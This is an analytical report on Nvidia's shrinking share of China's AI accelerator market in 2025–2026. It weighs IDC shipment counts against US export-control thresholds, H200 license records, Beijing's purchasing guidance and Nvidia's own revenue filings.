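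Still, every firm that gives figures for successive years shows foreign or Nvidia sales losing share. Shares calculated from IDC's count put Chinese makers at about 49% of the market in the second half of 2025 and 62% in the first half of 2026, which fits the DIGITIMES report that Chinese chips had passed half of the market by July 2026. A shipment tracker is good evidence for the direction and rough size of a change this large, and for rank when the gaps are wide. But Nvidia led Huawei by only 106,000 units in the first half of 2026, far less than the 750,000-unit difference between IDC's and DIGITIMES's counts of Chinese chips for 2025, so a modest change in what is counted could reverse the order.

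A tracker counts units and doesn't measure their computing power or how much they are used. In the first half of 2024, China's AI computing centers made 1.7 billion card-hours available and customers used 560 million of them, about a third, according to an estimate relayed by ChinaTalk. A tracker also can't show what caused a decline, because a sale that Washington blocked and a sale that Beijing discouraged both lower the count in the same way.

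### Nvidia's 95%

Accounts of Nvidia's decline often start from the 95% share that Huang says the company had in China before the US controls. Tom's Hardware, for example, compares it with IDC's figure of 55% for 2025. The 95% is Nvidia's own figure, and it is higher than the available unit counts.

*Global and China AI Server Market Size* (Adrian, 2025) counts about 1.09 million accelerator cards on China's open market in 2022, the year the controls began. Nvidia had 85% of them and Huawei about 10%. The post, on a circuit-board supplier's website, cites no source for its data, but IDC's count for 2023 is similar. In that count, Chinese brands had 14% of chips, which leaves at most 86% for Nvidia and all other foreign suppliers combined.

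Huang's 95% may have been a share of revenue. Adrian puts the price of an average Chinese AI server at 40% to 50% of the price of one with Nvidia's A100. If all of Nvidia's rivals had sold at that fraction of its prices in 2022, Nvidia's 85% of cards would have brought in 92% to 93% of revenue, close to Huang's figure. The 95% could also refer to a narrower product, such as chips for training large models, or to a year before 2022. In each of these cases, it isn't comparable with Nvidia's 34% of units for 2026. Nvidia's share of units fell by about 51 percentage points from 2022, not the 61 points implied by Huang's figure.

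Nvidia's sales in China also grew after the controls began, which the 95% figure doesn't show. Its 85% share of the 2022 market works out to about 930,000 cards, and IDC counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards in 2025. If the two counts are comparable, Nvidia's shipments more than doubled while its share fell by 30 points, because Chinese makers grew even faster from a small base.

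## What Washington and Beijing have allowed

Nvidia accelerators need approval from both Washington and Beijing to reach data centers in mainland China. The US government publishes most of its rules in the Federal Register, its official journal. Beijing has published very little, and most of what outsiders know about its position comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, so the record is much less reliable on the Chinese side.

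### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, announced its first broad limits on AI chips on October 7, 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales to China of certain advanced computing chips and computers containing them. The bureau gave China's military modernization as the reason.

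The 2022 rule applied only to chips that had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. The score was a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Nvidia then reduced the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800, which performed as many operations per second as the A100.

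BIS closed that gap a year later. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that link speed would no longer count. BIS kept the performance threshold and added a "performance density" threshold to prevent new workarounds. Exporters of chips just below the limits would have to notify the government, which would decide within 25 days whether they also needed a license. BIS exempted chips for consumer products. It also extended the license requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery, so that they could not buy through foreign subsidiaries.

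On the same day, BIS put two Chinese chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries on its Entity List. Chip factories abroad then needed a US license to supply them. Moore Threads nevertheless shipped at least 50,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, by IDC's count.

The revision, also titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), includes comments on the 2022 rule. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the rule was too broad and that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by U.S. exports. BIS answered that it shared the concern about an uneven playing field and wanted its controls as focused as possible.

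### How the technical test works

The 2023 rule uses two numbers:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying speed by bit length cancels most of that advantage. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way. The rule excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" data, where the chip can skip many of the zeros.

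Without the second test, on density, a manufacturer could divide a powerful design into several small chips, each with a TPP below the limit, and let the buyer connect them. A small chip with a lot of computing power has a high density, so it fails this test. To pass, the manufacturer would have to spread the same performance over more silicon, which makes the chip more expensive.

For data-center chips going to China, the thresholds are:

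| Requirement | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| License | 4,800 or more | Any |
| License | 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more |
| Notification | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Notification | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centers is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800.

The next table applies the test to three Nvidia products. The TPP and density figures are calculations from Nvidia's specifications.

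| Product | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Result under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | License |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No license or notification |
| RTX 5880 Ada | 554 | about 4,430 | 609 | 7.3 | Exempt as a workstation card |

The H100 has more than three times the permitted TPP. Nvidia made the H20 for China from the same die, but with far less usable computing power. Its TPP and density are just under the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2, so it avoids even the notification requirement.

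The 2023 test did not measure memory. The H20's memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100, so the H20 can be faster at decode despite having 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed.

The RTX 5880 Ada is a workstation card that Nvidia also designed with the Chinese market in mind. Its density is well above 5.92, so it would need a license if Nvidia sold it for data centers. The more powerful RTX 6000 Ada uses the same die but has a TPP of about 5,830, which is too high for the exemption. The exemption depends on how Nvidia designs and markets a card, and a buyer can still install an exempt card in a server.

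### The H20 license and the 15% arrangement

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. AMD's MI308, a comparable product for China, needed a license as well. The government notified the companies directly and did not change the published thresholds, which the H20 still fell below.

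Washington relented within months, and Nvidia announced in July that the government had promised to grant licenses. In August, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. President Trump confirmed the arrangement.

The arrangement's legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for license applications. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

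### Beijing's instructions in 2025

By then, the Chinese government had raised its own objections. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 and submit documents. It cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The published summons is one of the few official documents on the Chinese side. The CAC did not ban the H20, but in August Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work.

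Nvidia's next product for China was the RTX Pro 6000D. It used ordinary graphics memory instead of high-bandwidth memory, and Reuters put its bandwidth at about 1,400 gigabytes per second, roughly a third of the H20's. That kept it under the limits the US had set in April. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the card and cancel their orders. The newspaper's sources said some companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. But Reuters had reported a day earlier that large Chinese companies had shown little interest in the card, so the instruction may have stopped fewer sales than those plans suggest.

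Reuters reported that government guidance in November required new data centers with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Unlike the CAC's instruction, the guidance applied to every foreign supplier but not to privately funded data centers. The government did not publish the text, so it is unclear how the guidance defines state funding or how strictly local officials have applied it. IDC's finding that government bodies and telecom operators have adopted non-GPU chips is consistent with the guidance.

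### The terms for selling the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the US would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. The government would receive 25% of the proceeds, according to an analysis on the legal website JD Supra. BIS released the corresponding rule on January 13, 2026. In its announcement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), bureau head Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled H200 sales would strengthen American technology.

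The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on January 15. BIS previously reviewed applications for such chips with a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just within them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 far exceeds both. The H200's TPP is almost seven times that of the H20, which Washington had blocked eight months before Trump's announcement.

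An applicant also has to meet several conditions:

- **American supply:** Exports must not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity from chips meant for them.
- **Volume:** Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the US since launch.
- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory must check every shipment in the US before export. It may test a sample.
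- **Users:** The chips may not go to military users. The buyer must screen its customers, and the applicant must list intended remote users in China and several other countries.
- **Security:** The applicant must describe how the buyer will physically protect the chips.

The volume limit makes this route almost useless for a chip designed only for China. If Nvidia sold few or no H20s to American customers, the limit, which is half of that number, would be close to zero.

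Case-by-case review also applies only to exports from the US. Exports from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the US for testing. The government can collect its share when such chips enter the country, through a separate 25% tariff that Trump imposed on them in January under a trade law known as Section 232. This avoids an explicit tax on exports, which was the main legal weakness of the 15% arrangement.

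### H200 approvals and deliveries

Licenses under the new policy came long before deliveries. Beijing was already resisting when BIS published the rule. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cites an earlier statement by White House adviser David Sacks that China was "rejecting" the H200. Reuters reported in mid-January that Chinese customs officials had told their agents not to let the chip in, and in late January that Beijing had approved a first batch.

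If Beijing did approve a batch, the approval did not lead to prompt sales. David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress on February 24 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, Washington had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had still delivered none, according to the Reuters reporters Shepardson and Freifeld.

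Reluctance at the top of BIS does not seem to have caused the delay. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total for all buyers might be below 200,000.

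On July 14, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) adds that he was referring to Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

On August 18, the Financial Times reported the first substantial deliveries, citing two people with knowledge of the matter. Deccan Chronicle carried a Reuters summary, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, and a few other companies could soon get similar shipments. Washington had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers. Regulators told them they could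 ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) also reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

In November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal authority to publish confidential AI chip license records. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), reports that 3.4 million chips were requested and more than 879,000 approved. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number approved as 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba.

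These numbers do not match the Financial Times's "up to 100,000" per company. This may partly be because Tencent's total includes its subsidiaries and the records cover AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. For the size of the approvals, the license records are better evidence than a rounded figure from unnamed sources. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records cover licenses from December 2025 to May 2026 and mark them "Approved, not shipped". Because the records show no deliveries, the Financial Times report remains the best evidence for those.

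| Stage | Number of chips | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked Washington to approve | 3.4 million | Nvidia and AMD |
| Washington approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 | Nvidia and AMD |
| Beijing was considering as a total in July 2026 | Possibly under 200,000 | H200 |
| ByteDance and Tencent had received by mid-August 2026 | About 20,000 | H200 |

Washington thus approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to export. The reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent equal about 2% of the approved number.

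US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an H200 needs the same license to go there as to the mainland. IDC may not include Hong Kong in its China figures, so a chip shipped there could appear in US records as an export to China but be missing from those figures.

Chips in Hong Kong are not necessarily in use. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* also says that the city cannot supply enough power for the chips companies must keep there.

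In November, EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) gave a much larger estimate of 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong for onward shipment. This estimate is unconfirmed and probably much too high. It would be more than two-thirds of all the Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington had approved by May, and nearly all of the 600,000 would have had to arrive after Kessler's testimony in mid-July. In late August, Nvidia also still expected no data-center revenue from China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

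The same article has firmer evidence that H200s remained scarce on the mainland. A university procurement result from October listed two of the cards at 437,350 yuan each, and one seller quoted about three times the price of a year earlier for an eight-chip server.

### The rules in force in December 2026

The 2023 thresholds still determine which data-center chips need a license for direct sale to China, and the January 2026 policy determines which license applications BIS will consider case by case. Applications for more powerful chips, such as the B200 and B300, still face a presumption of denial.

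In November, BIS added a rule, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by using data centers in other countries. The rule took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires licenses for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operations. A third change makes it harder for foreign factories to show that chips they make for unapproved designers fall outside the controls, which could affect Chinese designers that manufacture abroad.

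Companies in China still need government approval to import Nvidia's chips, and by mid-November Beijing had not approved H200 imports on a large scale, EconoTimes reports.

### What companies could sell and buy from January to June 2026

None of the November changes applied during the half-year that IDC counted. Licensed H200s can account for very little of Nvidia's 678,000 units, because Nvidia had delivered none by May and Kessler still called exports minimal two weeks after the period ended. Most of the units must therefore be other products or chips that arrived without a US license.

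The table shows what Washington and Beijing have allowed for each group of products. The entries for Beijing are based mainly on news reports because it did not publish its instructions.

| Product | US rules | Chinese position | Practical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | License required, with a presumption of denial | Import approval required | No realistic legal route |
| Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X | Case-by-case review from January 15, presumption of denial before that | Import approval required. Officials did not tell companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s until July | Many licenses, almost no H200 deliveries |
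| Nvidia H20 and AMD MI308 | License required since April 2025 | Officials urged companies to avoid the H20 | Legal with a license, but the H20 was unwelcome |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000D | Nvidia designed it to stay within the limits | The CAC told large technology companies in September 2025 to stop testing and ordering it | Legal to sell, but closed to those buyers |
| Workstation cards with a TPP below 4,800, such as the RTX 5880 Ada | No license for ordinary civilian buyers | No reported ban on the RTX 5880 Ada | The most open route for Nvidia |
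| Any foreign AI chip for a new state-funded data center | Depends on the chip | Guidance from November 2025 required domestic chips | Closed |
| Domestic chips | Restrictions on manufacturing abroad | Officials encouraged them, and required them in new state-funded data centers | Open, within the limits of supply |

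## What Nvidia's accounts say about its China sales

IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators going to Chinese data centers in the first half of 2026, but Nvidia told investors it was shut out of China's market for data-center computing. Both could be right, because IDC may count a workstation card in a Chinese server as a data-center accelerator, while Nvidia records it as a workstation sale.

### Nvidia's statements about China

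Nvidia took in billions of dollars from Chinese customers in the spring of 2026. So when Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, put the company's share in China at zero that May, he was almost certainly talking about chips built for AI data centers. Huang often complained about the US controls. He argued that they had forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion Chinese market for AI chips to Huawei, 凤凰网 reports.

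Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors on November 19, 2025, that "sizable purchase orders never materialized in the quarter", according to a transcript reposted by climateerinvest (2025). She blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. She was referring to data-center compute products, and the H20 was the main one Nvidia then had licenses to sell there.

Nvidia (2026) made its clearest statement in the quarterly report it filed on August 26, writing that it was "effectively foreclosed from competing in China's data center computing/compute market". It added that it could still ship uncontrolled products, "such as gaming and workstation GPUs". It also wrote that it could not make a competitive data-center product for wide sale in China that both the US and Chinese governments would approve.

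Nvidia opposes the controls, so it has a motive to stress what they cost the company. But investors can sue over false statements to the market, and the same report describes one such class action that has been running since 2018. The filing therefore deserves more weight than Huang's remarks.

### How Nvidia assigns revenue to China

Nvidia's China figure includes Hong Kong and is based on where its direct customers have their headquarters. Direct customers are companies that buy from Nvidia, such as distributors, server makers and cloud companies. Revenue therefore counts as Chinese if a Hong Kong manufacturer builds Nvidia chips into servers for a European buyer, and as Taiwanese if a Taiwanese manufacturer builds the servers for a Chinese internet company. Nvidia's revenue from Taiwan was $39.0 billion in the six months to July 26, 2026, three times its revenue from China. If goods accounting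 for a tenth of that Taiwan revenue went to China, they would equal about 30% of the reported China revenue.

*Segment Information*, a note from Nvidia's annual report copied on edgar.tools, shows that the company adopted this method in the autumn of 2025 and recalculated earlier years. China figures Nvidia published before then are not comparable with the ones below.

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January, so fiscal 2027 began on January 26, 2026. Its first two quarters ended on April 26 and July 26. Together they cover all but the first 25 of the 181 days in IDC's half-year, and they also include 26 days of July.

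Only Nvidia's annual accounts are audited. The latest, in its *Form 10-K* (2026), run to January 25, 2026, so they cover just 25 days of the period that IDC counted. Only unaudited quarterly reports, such as Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to April, cover the rest. An audit would make the dollar amounts more reliable, but it would not show how many chips were sold or which country they ended up in.

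### China revenue from 2025 to 2026

The table sets Nvidia's China revenue beside IDC's unit counts for the closest calendar half-year. Asterisks mark calculated figures.

| Fiscal half-year | China revenue | Share of Nvidia's revenue* | Nvidia units in IDC's count | China revenue per unit* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 to July 27, 2025 | $13.6 billion | 15% | 1.21 million* | $11,300 |
| July 28, 2025 to January 25, 2026 | $6.0 billion* | 5% | 0.99 million* | $6,100 |
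| January 26 to July 26, 2026 | $12.4 billion | 7% | 678,000 | $18,300 |

The last column shows the most Nvidia could have earned per accelerator from customers based in China, rather than a price, because it assumes Nvidia sold them nothing else.

China revenue doubled between the last two periods, while the number of accelerators fell by almost a third. Most of the increase came in the quarter to July, when China revenue was $7.9 billion, compared with about $4.6 billion in the previous quarter. Accelerators for Chinese data centers could explain the doubling only if their average price had roughly tripled, and Nvidia reports that it was shut out of the market for the expensive ones. The cause is unclear because Nvidia does not break down its China revenue by product. Sales of networking equipment and gaming products may have grown, or Chinese companies may have bought more goods for use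 or resale abroad.

The second half of 2025 is more informative about what IDC counts. Nvidia could sell almost no H20s in China then, yet IDC's figures imply that it shipped nearly a million accelerators there. Even if all of Nvidia's China revenue had come from those accelerators, they would have averaged about $6,100 each, far below the usual price of a high-end data-center chip. The unit figure is uncertain, but even the earlier, lower estimate of 790,000 units gives an average of at most about $7,600. IDC must have counted many cheap cards, or many chips that Nvidia sold to companies based outside China.

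### Write-downs on the H20 and H200

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20 in the quarter to April 27, 2025, after Washington required a license to export the chip to China. The charge covered unsold chips and supplies that Nvidia had already committed to buy. Fortune (2025) reported that the company sold no H20s to China in the next quarter, though it sold some of the stock elsewhere.

Export licenses did not restore Nvidia's H20 sales in China. By late October 2025, Nvidia had made only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, according to Game Industry Library (2025), which summarizes that quarter's filing. That is about 5,000 chips, assuming a price of $10,000 each. Nvidia attributes the low sales to restrictions by the Chinese government and reports that it was unable to sell its H20 inventory.

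Nvidia began receiving licenses for the H200 in February 2026, but Beijing restricted these sales too. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments in the first half of fiscal 2027, and later shipped a fraction of what the licenses allowed. It paid the 25% US tariff on these chips because it could not pass any of the cost on to its customers.

Nvidia describes the licensed amounts as "small". That is hard to reconcile with US records of 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips, unless most of those chips are AMD's or Nvidia means small relative to its worldwide sales.

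Nvidia reports that shipments of "Data Center Hopper products" to China made up less than 1% of its data-center revenue in the quarter to July 26, or under $890 million. The Hopper generation includes the H20, H100 and H200. If all the shipments were H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, the limit would be about 30,000 chips. If they were all H20s at $10,000, it would be about 89,000. Both numbers are small compared with 678,000, and some of the shipments may have been in July, after IDC's period ended.

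### What Nvidia's forecasts assume

In February 2026, Nvidia forecast revenue of $78 billion for the quarter to April, assuming no data-center compute revenue from China. It made the same assumption in May and again in August, when it forecast $108 billion for the quarter to October. Its November forecast of $130 billion for the following quarter also excludes this revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

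These forecasts show what management was willing to count on, and actual sales can differ. In May, Nvidia assumed no data-center compute revenue from China, but it shipped some Hopper chips there before the end of July. The assumption covers only data-center compute, so Nvidia could still have large sales of workstation cards, gaming cards and networking equipment in China.

### Products that could make up the 678,000

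Because the mix of products in IDC's total is unknown, the table sets out the evidence for each group that it could include.

| Product | Reason to think IDC counted it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Server makers may have held chips they bought before April 2025 | Nvidia could not sell its own stock |
| Licensed H200 | Nvidia shipped some before July 26 | At most tens of thousands, some probably after June |
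| Workstation and gaming cards | Nvidia can still ship them to China | IDC may exclude them from data-center accelerators |
| RTX Pro 6000D | Nvidia designed it to meet US limits | Beijing told large technology companies to cancel their orders |
| A100, A800, H100 and H800 | Resellers may have had stored or used chips | Nvidia needs a license to sell them to China |
| B200 and B300 | Other companies may have brought them in without a license | No realistic legal route |

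Nvidia lists some of its cheaper cards as needing a license for sale to China, including the L4 and L40S server cards and the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

Among Nvidia's possible sales to China, workstation cards have the best support in its accounts. Nvidia reports PCs and workstations under Edge Computing, separately from Data Center. Worldwide Edge Computing revenue rose 28% from a year earlier to $13.6 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027. Nvidia attributed the growth in the quarter to July to "strong sales of Blackwell workstations", which use the generation of chips after Hopper. The accounts do not show how many of the cards went to China, but they are consistent with the reported million gaming and workstation GPUs discussed in the next section.

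The boundary between Data Center and Edge Computing is also loose in Nvidia's own accounts. Nvidia also divides its total revenue by business segment, and its Graphics segment consists of GPUs for gaming, PCs and workstations. That segment's revenue was $15.0 billion in the half-year, $1.4 billion more than Edge Computing's, so at least $1.4 billion of it must appear under Data Center. Nvidia therefore appears to sell some graphics cards into data centers, which would have to be true for a count of accelerators in Chinese data centers to include workstation cards.

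### Comparing the count with the revenue

Multiplying 678,000 by a price gives a rough test of each possible mix. Nvidia does not publish its prices, so the test uses assumed round prices of $3,000 for a gaming or mid-range workstation card, $10,000 for a top workstation or server card, and $30,000 for a chip such as the H200 or B200.

Nvidia's China revenue for January to June 2026 was about $11.0 billion, if its sales were spread evenly within each reporting period. This estimate consists of about $0.8 billion for the first 25 days of January, about $4.6 billion for the quarter to April and $5.6 billion for the 65 days from April 27 to June 30.

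| Assumed average price | Value of 678,000 units | Compared with China revenue of $11.0 billion | Compared with worldwide Edge Computing revenue of $13.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $2.0 billion | 18% | 15% |
| $10,000 | $6.8 billion | 62% | 50% |
| $30,000 | $20.3 billion | 185% | 150% |

Nvidia cannot have sold all the chips to customers based in China at the high price, because they would have cost nearly twice what those customers paid Nvidia for everything. If the total were a mix of $3,000 cards and $30,000 chips, at most about 330,000, or just under half, could be the expensive ones. That maximum would leave no revenue for networking equipment, gaming laptops or anything else Nvidia sells in China, so the real limit for direct sales must be lower.

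Nvidia's accounts also do not fit a total made up mainly of H20s and H200s sold under license. Nvidia's limit on Hopper shipments allows for far too few of these chips in the quarter to July. In the quarter before that, it had not delivered any H200s and could not sell its H20s.

The middle price fits within China revenue but still seems high. At that price, the cards would be worth $6.8 billion, or half of Nvidia's worldwide revenue from Edge Computing, which includes PCs, game consoles, workstations and other devices. That is hard to believe unless Nvidia recorded many of the cards under Data Center. An average closer to $3,000 is more plausible, so most of the 678,000 cards were probably ones Nvidia could sell without a US license, and many were probably workstation or gaming models.

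This explanation depends on IDC's definition, which is not public. If IDC excludes workstation and gaming cards, most of the 678,000 must be old stock or chips that reached China through other companies. At $30,000 each, all 678,000 would equal about 12% of Nvidia's worldwide data-center revenue for the half-year. Diversion on that scale seems unlikely, though the accounts alone are not enough to rule it out.

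Nvidia's accounts cannot rule out that a smaller number of restricted chips reached China. If a company based in Taiwan or the US bought B200s from Nvidia and someone later took them to China, Nvidia would record the revenue under Taiwan or the US. At the same assumed price, 100,000 such chips would be worth $3.0 billion, less than 2% of Nvidia's $164.3 billion in data-center revenue for the six months.

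## The million Nvidia cards and the orders that followed

The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs in a year to make up for a shortage of AI computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* summarized the story on October 13, the day Reuters published IDC's count. Many of those cards may be among the 678,000 Nvidia accelerators that IDC counted, so adding the two figures could count some cards twice.

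### A million cards in a year

The newspaper cited industry insiders who saw the purchases as a sign that China still relies heavily on American AI hardware. It also reported that domestic AI chip output had doubled in 2026 but still could not meet demand from China's biggest technology companies. That growth is consistent with IDC's figures, which imply that shipments from suppliers other than Nvidia rose by roughly 90% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

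"A single year" could mean the twelve months to October 2026, in which case about 500,000 of the cards would fall in IDC's half-year, or only the part of 2026 that had passed, in which case about 630,000 would. Both estimates assume the companies bought at a steady rate.

The best-documented model is the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) put the cheapest American listings above $5,000 in September, up from a launch price of $1,999 the year before. In China the price passed 50,000 yuan (about $7,400), according to *2300多亿抢工作站显卡，大厂等它来救急* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews. The column also mentions reports that some companies were modifying 5090s or building special servers around them to sell AI computing power, while some traders held cards back, hoping for higher prices.

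Some of the million cards may not comply with export controls, although Tom's Hardware describes them as compliant. The standard RTX 5090 is more powerful than the RTX 4090, which Nvidia lists as needing a license for sale to China. Nvidia made a slower version, the RTX 5090D, for Chinese buyers.

### How a graphics card runs AI models

Gaming and workstation cards do the same kinds of calculation as Nvidia's data-center chips and run the same software. They differ mainly in memory and in how they connect to one another.

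In September 2026, Nvidia quietly listed a workstation card, the RTX Pro 5500, that Chinese companies have since ordered in very large numbers. Like the RTX 5090, it uses the GB202 chip with 21,760 processing cores. The table compares both cards with the H200 data-center chip. The memory figures come from the DoNews column for the two cards and from Nvidia's specifications for the H200. The last three rows are calculations.

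| | RTX 5090 | RTX Pro 5500 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 84 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 1,398 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |
| Most tokens per second in one conversation, for a model with 30 GB of parameters | 60 | 47 | 160 |
| Cards or chips needed to hold 70 GB of parameters | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cards or chips needed to hold 385 GB of parameters | 13 | 5 | 3 |

A company can put a complete copy of a small model on every card and send each user's request to whichever card is free. The cards then exchange no data, so slow links between them do not matter. It can also split a larger model by giving each card a few of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, so that each card passes only a small intermediate result to the next.

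Graphics cards are slower than the H200 at decode, the phase in which a model generates its answer, because they use ordinary graphics memory instead of high-bandwidth memory. The RTX Pro 5500 is even slower than the gaming card on a model that fits on both. DoNews says Nvidia traded bandwidth for capacity to suit inference. The extra capacity helps, especially with models that use only some of their parameters for each token. But lower bandwidth slows inference, so Nvidia probably had another reason for reducing it. The RTX Pro 5500's bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second is almost exactly the figure Reuters gave for the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia designed to stay within US limits.

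Training a large model is much harder on these cards. It requires memory for the parameters, the corrections to them and running averages of those corrections. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. That would fill 14 RTX Pro 5500s or 35 RTX 5090s before they had processed any text.

The cards must also combine their corrections to the model at every training step. Nvidia's current gaming and workstation cards exchange them through the computer's expansion slots, which carry about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, while the H200's dedicated links carry 450. Sending 140 gigabytes of corrections once would take 2.2 seconds through the slot and 0.3 seconds over the H200's links, and a training run repeats the exchange many thousands of times. Companies can still use the cards to train small models or adjust existing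 ones.

### Whether IDC counted the cards

The effect of the million cards on Nvidia's market share depends on how many of them IDC counted. The table assumes that Chinese companies bought 500,000 of the cards between January and June 2026 and installed them all in mainland data centers. The Nvidia and Huawei shares in the first row are IDC's figures, and all the other percentages are calculations.

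| Treatment of the 500,000 cards | Nvidia | Huawei | All Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC's published count, if it includes them all | 34% | 28% | 62% |
| IDC included half, and the rest are added | 41% | 25% | 55% |
| IDC included none, and all are added | 47% | 23% | 50% |
| IDC included them all, and all are removed | 12% | 38% | 83% |

If IDC left out all the cards, Nvidia actually shipped 1,178,000 of 2,508,000 units, about twice as many as Huawei. If IDC left out 630,000 cards rather than 500,000, Nvidia's share would be about 50%.

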